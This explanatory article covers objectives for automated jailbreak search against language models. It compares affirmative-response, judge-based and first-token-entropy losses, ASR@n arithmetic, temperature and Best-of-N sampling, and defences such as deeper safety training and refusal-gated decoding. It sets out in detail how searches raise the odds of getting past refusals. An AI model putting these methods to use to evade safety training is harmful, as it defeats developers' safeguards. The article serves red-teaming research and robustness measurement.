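# Label-free objectives for adversarial prompt search against language models

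## How automated red-teaming searches for prompts, and where labels enter

Automated red-teaming uses software to find inputs that make an AI system misbehave, so that the people responsible for it can fix the fault or at least measure it. For language models, this mostly means jailbreaking, which is finding a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People used to write such prompts by hand. From 2023, search algorithms took over much of the work, and AI agents now design the algorithms. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write whole red-teaming systems, keep the best and improve on them. Within a few generations, the systems succeeded on 96% of a standard set of harmful requests against the open model Llama-2-7B, and on 100% against Qwen3-8B.

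Any such search needs a numerical score to determine whether a change to the prompt helped. The obvious choice is a rating of how harmful the resulting response is, usually given by a second model, called the judge. A label-free objective does not use that rating. The main example below measures only how evenly the model being tested, called the target model, spreads its probability over the options for the first piece of its response.

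### Tokens, sampling and refusal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. If $q$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of these single steps:

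$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A prompt fixes a distribution over responses, and which response a user sees depends on how the software picks tokens. It can always take the most probable next token, which gives the greedy response, or it can sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values concentrate the draw on the most likely tokens, and zero means greedy decoding by convention. Above zero, two runs with different random seeds can give different answers to the same prompt. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that some models vary a little even at temperature zero.

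Refusal training shifts the model's distribution over responses towards refusals. Developers fine-tune the model, typically on human preferences between pairs of responses, until a refusal is by far the most likely response to a harmful request. Other responses still have some probability. Each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so the opening strongly influences the rest of the response. For example, a response that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse.

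### The search loop

A prompt search starts from a request that the target model refuses. It proposes changed versions of the prompt, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats until the budget runs out. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, fit most published attacks into this loop with two settings, the number of rounds and the number of responses sampled from the target model in each round. Some attacks use nearly all of their budget to improve the prompt and sample one response at the end, while others barely improve the prompt and sample thousands of responses.

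*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the reference point for methods that improve a prompt step by step. GCG leaves the request as it is and adjusts a string of extra tokens after it. Tokens are discrete, so gradient methods can't change them by small amounts as they do with the pixels of an image. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate roughly which single-token swaps are promising, computes the true score for a batch of those swaps and keeps the best one. It needs the model's weights, and the strings it finds usually look like gibberish. Other methods have a second language model read the target model's last response and rewrite the prompt in ordinary prose. Yuan and colleagues note that this textual feedback is rich but coarse, while a numerical score gives finer guidance.

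Reports of an attack's strength tend to conflate the search method, the search objective and the final test, which can vary separately. The search method determines which candidate prompts to try, and the search objective is the score used to rank them. After the search, the final test determines whether a response counts as a success.

Changing either the search method or the objective alone can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce the exact target text for 88 of 100 harmful strings, while AutoPrompt, an earlier and very similar search, did so for 25. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) replaced GCG's objective with a judge-based one, kept its other parameters the same, and roughly doubled its success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama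 3 8B.

The final test has changed most since 2023. Early work counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list, which includes "I'm sorry" and the single word "illegal".

Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases takes little compute, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't Say No* that a test that checks only the opening of a response misses a later refusal, while one that checks the whole response can mistake a harmful answer for a refusal because it ends with a disclaimer. Most work now uses judge models instead of the list, though they also make errors.

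*AgenticRed* uses the same classifier as a judge to guide the search and to count successes. This saves effort, but a search that optimizes for a judge's score may find responses that merely fool the judge, and counting successes with the same judge cannot reveal these errors. A label-free search at least does not optimize prompts against the judge.

### The affirmative-response objective

For most of the field's short history the standard search objective has been the likelihood that the target model begins its response with a fixed compliant phrase, on the pattern of "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If $y^\star$ is that phrase and $q$ the modified prompt, the search minimises

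$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\log P(y^\star \mid q)$$

Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer but chose an opening phrase instead. A request has many possible answers, the target model may assign the chosen one a low probability, and a string written for one request can't be reused for another. An opening phrase avoids most of these problems. Their intuition was that a model that has begun to comply is in a state where it will probably continue.

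They made the phrase repeat the request because a search that aimed only at the first token could succeed by getting the model to drop the request and do something harmless, such as say "Sure" and then tell a joke. Any objective that uses only the first token, including first-token entropy, raises the same concern.

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal objective as the total probability of all responses that are harmful and complete. There are far too many of these to add up, so the search maximises the probability of the opening phrase instead. This is the total probability of every response that begins with the phrase, including those that turn into refusals, trail off or change the subject. A search can therefore raise it by making harmless responses more likely.

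One weakness is that the target model may be very unlikely to produce the phrase. When Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, gave Llama-3-8B a plainly harmful request, the probability of "Here" as the first word of the reply was about 4 in a million, while that of "Sure" was about 8 in a quadrillion, some 500 million times lower. Because the loss is logarithmic, a search that targets "Sure" starts with a loss about 20 units higher, although the difference in wording has nothing to do with harm. When Zhu and colleagues shortened the start of the target from "Sure, here" to "Here" and reran GCG on Llama-3, the final losses fell and the success rate rose.

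The more serious problem is that the model can produce the phrase and still not comply. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard objective on four models and labelled 800 responses by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on every model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely did and usually gave an answer that was incomplete, off-topic or not serious. Prompts with a lower loss drew fewer direct refusals but more of the other failures, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search and wrote the phrase into the start of the response, which amounts to a loss of zero. This eliminated refusals at the outset, but most of the other failures remained. A weak search method is unlikely to explain them, since no search took place.

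Geisler and colleagues report one case in which GCG found a prompt that gave the target phrase a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model completed the sentence harmlessly. Thompson and Sklar offer a partial explanation. Their searches kept finding prompts that contained part of the target phrase, which made Llama-2 more likely to repeat the phrase. The loss fell quickly, but the model then went back to refusing.

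Another problem is that implementations often average the loss over the tokens of the phrase. Zhou and colleagues argue that this hides the token that matters most. Suppose the first token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 1%, and the other nine are near certain once it is in place. The average loss is only about 0.46, yet 99 responses in 100 begin some other way. In their trial, the prompt with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate, either over the whole run or among the candidates from the last step.

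The standard opening phrases are widely known, so developers can train models against them. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritise this, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that some have already taught models to avoid these openings or to recover after producing one. The evidence is circumstantial. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard phrases with ones chosen for each model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%, which they read as a sign that safety training had not generalised to unfamiliar openings. But they had also chosen the new phrases because they were easy to elicit and led to full answers, so the increase does not isolate the effect of training.

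These faults all make a model look more robust than it is. Geisler and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better score always means a stronger attack. When an attack fails under an inconsistent objective, the failure is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Attacks on Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful output, succeeded 2% of the time under the affirmative-response objective and 50% of the time under Geisler and colleagues' judge-based objective.

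The old objective is still in use. Yuan and colleagues describe Claudini, a 2026 system in which AI agents research attack algorithms, and the system minimises the loss on a forced opening.

### Sorting objectives by the supervision they need

In machine learning, a label is usually the right answer attached to an example. In adversarial prompt search, it can be a phrase that the response should match or a score for how harmful the response is. "Label-free" can therefore mean that the search uses no judgement of harmfulness or, more strictly, that it uses no target response either.

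| What the search needs | What the score measures | Where a judgement of harm enters | Label-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target response | Probability of a given opening | Not in the score; a person or model wrote the opening | Wide sense only |
| A list of refusals | Probability of the listed phrases, which the search lowers | Not in the score; a person wrote the list | Wide sense only |
| A reference model | Closeness of the target model to a copy that does not refuse | In the data used to train the copy | Doubtful |
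| A judge | Harm scores of sampled responses | At every step | No |
| The target model alone | A property of its own probabilities, such as first-token entropy | Nowhere | Strict sense |

Real attacks often fit more than one row of the table. Zhou and colleagues lower the probability of listed refusals, because refusals are few and predictable while harmful answers vary widely, but they also keep an affirmative target. Thompson and Sklar force the first few tokens, then push the target model to imitate a copy of itself that they had fine-tuned on harmful responses. The copy never scores anything for harm, but it does reflect the judgement of whoever assembled its training data, which is why the table entry is qualified.

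Labels can also enter before the search begins. *AdvPrefix* looks like a plain target-response method during the search, but it selects its target phrases beforehand, partly by forcing the model to start with each one and using a judge to check what the model writes next. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar during the search. It samples responses from the target model, uses a scorer to pick the most harmful and relevant one, and makes that the next target. This addresses the problem of unnatural phrases, but the search then depends on the scorer throughout.

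The last row contains the entropy objective, which Beyer and colleagues propose as a proof of concept. It requires no phrase, list, second model or score.

Even then, the experiment around the search uses many labels. Choosing the requests means judging which ones are harmful, and that judgement can be wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found many that no reasonable reading of the providers' policies would forbid. Of the ten under the heading of political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers an acceptable request has not failed, whichever objective the search used.

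"Label-free" describes only the objective that guides the search, so someone or something still has to decide which responses are harmful. Beyer and colleagues use no judge in their entropy search, but they then grade every response with one, StrongREJECT. An attacker would have much the same need, because fifty responses with one harmful answer among them are useful only to someone who can tell which one it is.

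### The harm score and ASR@n

A judge reads a response $y$ and returns a harm score $h(y)$, usually between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as possible). To count successes, an evaluator sets a threshold $\tau$, which Beyer and colleagues put at 0.5. The attack success rate at $n$, or ASR@n, is then the share of requests for which at least one of $n$ sampled responses exceeds the threshold. For $K$ requests, with $y_{ij}$ the $j$-th response to request $i$:

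$$\mathrm{ASR@}n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le n} h(y_{ij}) > \tau\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the worst response to each request matters, so 49 refusals and one harmful answer count the same as 50 harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that, despite its name, the figure is a share of requests, not of attacks.

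Papers differ in what they resample at each attempt. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each attempt as a run of the whole pipeline, with a new adversarial prompt, response and verdict. Others keep the prompt fixed and resample only the response.

For a fixed prompt the arithmetic is short. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sampled response counts as harmful. If the responses are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

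$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single response has a 1% chance of success. Fifty responses have about a 39% chance of including at least one success, and 69 have about a 50% chance. When $np$ is small, the chance of at least one success in $n$ responses is close to $np$, so doubling the number of responses nearly doubles it. Independence is a mild assumption, since separate draws from the same prompt do not influence one another.

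Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison that shows how much success rates depend on $n$. An earlier study had reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B for a method that varies the sampling settings, against 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while GCG had only one. With 392 responses, a prompt whose single-response probability of success is only 1% succeeds 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things and cannot be used to rank the methods.

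Sampling improves on greedy decoding only when more than one response is drawn. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, greedy responses succeeded 16.4% of the time and single samples 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

ASR@n measures exposure, so a high value does not mean that an attack is reliable. Monteuuis and colleagues test reliability by accepting a prompt only if all of $k$ attempts succeed, which has probability $p^k$ if the responses are independent. For a prompt that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. A developer whose model answers millions of people has more reason to worry about the first number, because the attack will succeed for somebody. The value of $p$ depends on the prompt, the target model, the sampling settings and the judge. It also varies between requests,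 so putting an average $p$ into the ASR@n formula will not generally give the ASR@n of a set of requests.

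## Maximising the entropy of the first response token

Because ASR@n counts a request as a success if any one of $n$ responses is harmful, a search can raise it by making unusual responses more common, without changing the typical response. Beyer and colleagues built their label-free objective on this observation. Their search makes the target model spread its probability over many openings instead of favouring a particular one. They expect some of these openings to lead to compliance.

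### The loss

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If option $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one option has all the probability. It is highest when all options are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of options.

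The loss is the entropy of the first response token with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}(q) = -H\big(f_\theta(y_1 \mid q,\ y_1 \in S)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the candidate prompt, $y_1$ the first token of the response, $f_\theta$ the target model with weights $\theta$, and $S$ a set of allowed first tokens. We include the minus sign because methods such as GCG minimise their loss. The search changes only $q$, not the weights.

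The condition $y_1 \in S$ means that the calculation drops every token outside $S$ and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

$$p_S(v) = \frac{P(v \mid q)}{\sum_{u \in S} P(u \mid q)}$$

$S$ leaves out control tokens, which mark structure such as the end of a text. If they counted, a search could raise the entropy by making the model more likely to stop before writing anything, which would produce only a harmless empty response. As a side effect, the rescaling makes the loss ignore how much probability lies outside $S$. A prompt that makes the model stop immediately 99% of the time could still score well if the remaining 1% was spread evenly over $S$. Such a prompt would be of little use unless the sampling software also blocked control tokens.

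Computing the loss takes one pass of the model over the prompt and no generated text, whereas the affirmative-response objective requires a probability for every token of its target phrase and a judge-based objective requires whole responses. GCG also requires the model's weights, but Beyer and colleagues note that someone without them could compute and optimise the entropy if the model's interface returned the raw scores for a single token. They report results for this objective only from GCG on open models, so optimising it without the weights remains a suggestion.

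A little calculus shows which changes lower the loss most. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model gives to token $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -p(v)\,\big(\log p(v) + H\big)$$

The factor $p(v)$ makes the derivative close to zero for tokens the model almost never uses, such as "Sure" in Thompson and Sklar's test of Llama-3-8B. Raising the probability of such a token therefore increases the entropy far less than shifting probability from the dominant token to alternatives that already have some. This may be why Beyer and colleagues found that the harmful answers produced by entropy search looked more like the model's normal writing.

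### A worked example

Suppose $S$ contains four tokens, only one of which begins a refusal. Suppose also that a tenth of the responses beginning with any of the other three are harmful, and that responses beginning with the refusal token never are.

| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the refusing opening | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Probability of each other opening | 0.01 | 0.15 |
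| Entropy | 0.17 nats | 1.18 nats |
| Probability of any non-refusing opening | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Probability $p$ that one response is harmful | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| Chance of a harmful response in 50 samples | 14% | 90% |
| Greedy response | Refusal | Refusal |

The search has raised the entropy most of the way to 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens. The probability that a single response is harmful rises fifteenfold, but only from 0.3% to 4.5%. Over 50 samples, the chance of at least one harmful response is $1 - 0.997^{50} \approx 0.14$ before the search and $1 - 0.955^{50} \approx 0.90$ after it.

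The greedy response does not change, because a refusal is still the most probable opening. An evaluator who looked only at greedy responses would conclude that the prompt had failed.

The result also depends on how the software samples tokens. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share and discards the rest. With a share of 90%, top-p keeps only the refusing token before the search, so sampling can't produce any other, but it keeps all four tokens after the search. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, so with $k$ of four or more the alternatives are available both before and after the search. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) makes the same point about refusals in general, and its tests on Llama 3.1 8B found jailbreaks more readily under top-k than under top-p. Beyer and colleagues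 used neither method, so their results don't show how well the objective works against a service that discards unlikely tokens. The example suggests that the search could matter more there, since it can restore first tokens that top-p would otherwise remove.

### When entropy rises and harm does not

Let $c(v)$ be the probability that a response opening with token $v$ turns out to be harmful. The probability of harm in one response is then

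$$p = \sum_v P(v \mid q)\, c(v)$$

Entropy depends only on the probabilities $P(v \mid q)$, not on $c(v)$. If all four tokens in the example instead open refusals, say "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As", and the search produces the same probabilities as before, the entropy still rises from 0.17 to 1.18 nats. But $c(v)$ is now zero for every token, so $p$ stays at zero and the search only makes the refusals more varied.

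Something close to this happens in a real model. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts that it refuses under greedy decoding. They flattened the distribution by raising the temperature, with no prompt search. The share of samples that began with a stock refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at a temperature of 1 to 47.3% at 2, but the share that were coherent and did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Refusals in other words, such as a remark that the act is illegal and unethical, replaced most of the lost stock phrases.

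Entropy can also be low when harm is high. If the 0.97 in the worked example moves to one of the non-refusing openings and the refusal is left with 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats again, as it was before the search. But the probability of a non-refusing opening is now 0.99, and $p$ is about 0.1, more than twice the value the search achieved. Yet an entropy search would rank this prompt below the one that still draws a refusal 55% of the time. The objective is therefore badly suited to finding prompts that work reliably, and Beyer and colleagues found that it looks weak when they draw only one response.

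The objective works only if the target model starts most of its refusals in the same few ways, and some of the openings that gain probability lead to compliance. Whether a model meets these conditions depends on how refusal training changed it.

### Why the first token matters so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how uniformly refusals begin. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Some newer models are just as repetitive. In tests by Howard and colleagues, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals to one set of harmful prompts opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The worked example's starting point, with 97% on one opening, is therefore plausible.

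Qi and colleagues then compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a safety-trained model given the beginning of a harmful answer predicted the rest much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

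Two of their experiments show how much the opening of a response affects whether the rest is harmful. Starting the responses of the base Llama-2-7B model with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%, although the model had no safety training. The safety-trained version produced no harmful responses on its own, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when its responses started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they started with the first 40.

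The training data is part of the explanation. People who write example responses don't usually start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. When training instead rewards or penalises the model's own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can easily predict the rest. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that position is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Training therefore changes the model's predictions for the first tokens, which are hard to predict, and barely changes those for later tokens. The proof assumes near-certainty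 at later positions, but in the paper's measurements the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at roughly one half. The theorem therefore describes an idealised form of a tendency in real models.

The entropy objective therefore targets the token where training has had most of its effect and where a different draw can change the response most. This concentration of training's effect also explains why a random sample sometimes gets past a refusal without any prompt search. If the first token drawn doesn't begin the usual refusal, the model may continue with text that safety training barely affected.

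The first token alone does not determine whether the model refuses, though. Howard and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. On all seven models they tested, it almost perfectly separated prompts that the model would refuse from those it would answer. For prompts that the model would refuse, the state already points towards refusal before the first token is drawn, and a different opening word may not change that. This fits Qwen2.5's continued refusals in new words. Experiments by Qi and colleagues show that a response's opening has a causal effect on what follows, but they used at least five tokens of a harmful answer, a much stronger push than one unusual first token.

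Models can also be attacked later in the response, not only at its start. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer partway through a refusal, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma 2 model went on to produce harmful content more than 75% of the time. This attack requires writing into the response, which someone who controls only the prompt cannot do.

Developers can extend safety training to later tokens in the response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which the response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that start the response with five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions. Beyer and colleagues found that their entropy search still worked against this model when they drew 50 samples. They conjecture that the model had learned to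 recover from only one kind of affirmative answer, while their search produces a wider range of openings.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a later training method that suppresses unsafe tokens well beyond the opening of a response. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of suppression averaged 9.0, against 3.3 for standard preference training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but its method moves the safety decision into a written assessment that comes before the answer. The difference from an unaligned model spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. A search that only diversified the first token would probably gain less against a model trained this way, because that token would no longer separate refusal from compliance.

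### Prompt search mostly removes refusals

A harmful response requires that the model does not refuse and that what it writes instead is actually harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Beyer and colleagues tracked both probabilities on the right-hand side during attacks. The judge's harm scores fell into rough clusters: refusals below 0.1, incomplete or irrelevant compliant answers at about 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. As GCG improved the prompts, refusals became rarer, but the share of harmful answers among the non-refusals hardly changed on any of the four models except the Llama 2 model with deeper safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern was the same for "harmful" thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

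They first suspected the affirmative-response objective, which rewards compliance but gives no credit for making a compliant answer more harmful. But when they ran Geisler and colleagues' judge-based version of GCG, the curves looked much the same. To test whether this was because the search and the success count used different judges, they repeated the attack with the same judge for both. The results were again similar, and they say the reason remains unclear.

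This is why an objective that contains no information about harm can compete with a judge. A judge should have the advantage of steering the search towards more harmful answers, which would raise $P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$. If that probability stays the same even when a judge guides the search, the search must be succeeding mainly by reducing refusals, which requires no information about harm. The worked example relied on the same regularity when it kept the share of harmful responses among non-refusing openings at one tenth.

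The evidence comes mainly from GCG and its judge-based variant, because the other three attacks that Beyer and colleagues examined often changed neither probability much. The curves also pool many requests. As a search proceeds, it starts to succeed on requests that failed at first, and if the answers to those are less harmful, they could hide an increase on the easier requests. The share may also differ slightly between objectives. Late in the runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy search produced relatively more responses with scores of 0.2 to 0.4 than the affirmative search did, which suggests that some of its extra openings led to weak answers.

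### Why not raise the temperature?

Anyone who controls the sampling settings can make the first token more random by raising the temperature, without a search. At temperature $T$, each token's probability becomes proportional to $p(v)^{1/T}$. In the worked example, a temperature of about 3.5 would lower the refusing token's probability from 0.97 to 0.55, as the search did.

But temperature applies to every token of the response. If it gave each token even a 1% chance of being nonsense, a 200-token response would contain at least one nonsense token 87% of the time, and each would disrupt the text after it. The entropy search flattens only the distribution over the first token, and the software can then sample the rest of the response at an ordinary temperature.

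Beyer and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by sampling responses to the unmodified requests at temperatures up to 2. Success peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Their main text and their appendix give slightly different success rates for sampling alone:

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | 50 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
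| Sampling alone, main text | 0.46 | – | 0.65 |
| Sampling alone, appendix, temperature 0.7 | – | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Sampling alone, appendix, temperature 1.0 | – | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Entropy search, then sampling | 0.84 | – | – |

The 0.65 in the main text matches neither appendix figure for 1,000 samples. The 0.46 is also hard to reconcile with the row for temperature 0.7, where twice as many samples gave only 0.44. These discrepancies don't affect the ranking, because even the highest figure for sampling alone, 0.71, is well below 0.84, and it took twenty times as many samples.

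A more serious problem is that the comparison matches the number of samples but leaves out the computation used by the search. The 0.84 came after 250 steps of GCG. Beyer and colleagues estimate that each step takes about as much computation as 92 samples, so the whole search took as much as roughly 23,000 samples. Sampling alone gained 0.15 to 0.17 when the number of samples rose from 100 to 1,000. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would reach 0.84 somewhere between 7,000 and 23,000 samples, with no more computation than the search used. It might well level off before then, so this is only a rough guide.

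A much shorter search allows a comparison without extrapolation. After five steps, the entropy objective reached 0.64 with 50 samples, using total computation equivalent to about 510 samples. Sampling alone reached 0.56 with 100 samples and 0.71 with 1,000 at a temperature of 1, so the two approaches look about equal for the same computation. The entropy search clearly reduces the number of responses that someone has to draw and check, which matters when a service limits queries or when checking each response is expensive.

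High temperatures also need not produce gibberish. Howard and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, with its default settings, produced degenerate text 70.5% of the time at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% of the time at 2. With p-less sampling, which discards unlikely tokens by a rule that adapts to how spread out the distribution is, the text stayed coherent at 2. They then drew ten responses to each of a set of prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, 3.2% of these prompts had at least one coherent response that did not refuse, compared with 15.6% at 2.

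So a high temperature can get past some refusals when the sampling method keeps the text readable. These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.84, because they count any non-refusal and the prompts include harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues compared their objective only with plain sampling and left methods that discard unlikely tokens to future work. A fair test of the objection would combine a high temperature with one of those methods and count harmful responses.

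Howard and colleagues propose a defence in which the software first generates the opening of the greedy response. If the opening matches a known refusal, the software completes and returns the greedy response. Otherwise, it starts again and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals under sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models. In the worked example, the greedy response is still a refusal after the search, so the defence would return that refusal all 50 times, and the chance of success would fall from 90% to zero.

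The entropy objective gives little reward for getting around this defence. With four tokens, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, so making the refusal less likely than the alternatives would lower the score. However, real searches do change some greedy responses. Howard and colleagues tested the defence on ordinary prompts, so its value against optimised ones is unknown.

### Entropy beyond the first token

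Beyer and colleagues found that applying the objective to more than one token worked no better than applying it to the first token alone, and sometimes made the responses incoherent.

The likely reason is the same one that limits temperature. Many different words can begin a sensible response, but only a few can come next partway through a sentence, so a prompt that makes the model spread its probability at that point makes the wrong words more likely. The result applies to text-only models. Some attacks on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do raise entropy at later tokens.

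## How success grows with the number of samples

The entropy objective looks weak when an evaluator draws one response but does much better over 50, so its value depends on how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. If a single prompt has a fixed probability $p$ of producing a harmful response, the probability of at least one harmful response in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. The general case is harder because attempts can use different prompts, and published success rates are averages over many requests that differ in difficulty.

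### Many responses to one prompt, or one response to each of many

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters and switching capitals, and sampled one response to each altered version. The method has no search objective because no version depends on how an earlier one scored, and it uses a judge only to detect success. With 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both were leading models in 2024. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked only once, with the request unaltered, the success rate was 0.6%.

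Much of this growth comes from varying the prompt. With 500 attempts per request, altered versions succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, depending on the model, or 3.5 to 22 times the rate for 500 responses to the unaltered request. The method also remained mostly effective at temperature zero, where responses to the same prompt hardly vary. On text models, its success rate fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

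Altered prompts that worked once usually failed when sampled again, though. Hughes and colleagues drew 100 new responses to each successful prompt at a temperature of 1, and about 30% were harmful on average, with a range from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures overstate the success rate of a typical altered prompt, because the test included only prompts that had already succeeded once.

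So there are two separate draws, one of the prompt and one of the response. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, puts both into one formula. Suppose an attacker makes $N$ random versions of a request and draws $M$ responses to each. If $p_a$ is the probability that a response to version $a$ is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1 - \Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_a)^M\big]\Big)^N$$

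where $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over versions. Suppose half of the possible versions have $p_a = 0.2$ and the other half never work. Fifty responses to one randomly chosen version succeed about 50% of the time, because half the time the version is a dud. One response to each of 50 versions succeeds 99.5% of the time. This holds generally: for a fixed number of responses, spreading them over more random versions never lowers the chance of success, because $(1-p)^M$ is a convex function of $p$.

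The advantage depends on the versions being random. A prompt search that has already found a version with $p_a = 0.2$ gains nothing by going back to random ones, since 50 responses to that version almost always include a success. Each new prompt must also be processed, which takes about 84% as much computation as generating a 256-token response, according to Beyer and colleagues' figures for GCG prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Fifty responses to 50 different prompts therefore take about 1.8 times as much computation as 50 responses to one.

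### Splitting a budget between search and sampling

In standard GCG, the single response at the end accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation, while Best-of-N spends nothing on improving the prompt. Beyer and colleagues treat the split between search and sampling as a budget problem. If a search runs for $T$ rounds and draws $n_t$ responses in round $t$, then, taking the responses within a round to be equally expensive, the attacker chooses $T$ and the $n_t$ to maximise the worst harm score found, subject to

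$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C^{\text{opt}}_t + n_t\,C^{\text{sample}}_t\right) \le B$$

Here $C^{\text{opt}}_t$ is the compute needed to improve the prompt once, $C^{\text{sample}}_t$ is the compute needed to generate one response, and $B$ is the total compute budget. All three are in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), so the results don't depend on the hardware.

Sampling a response takes much less compute than a search step. One step of GCG takes as much compute as sampling 92 responses. A step of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, is equivalent to about 35 responses of 256 tokens, and a step of Geisler and colleagues' judge-based GCG, which has to sample and score responses during the search, is equivalent to about 392.

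These ratios hold for short responses. A response four times as long takes roughly four times as much compute to generate, while the compute for a GCG step stays the same, so the ratio would drop from 92 to about 23. Sampling would have a much smaller advantage for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The budget also leaves out the compute used by the judge, which has to read every response.

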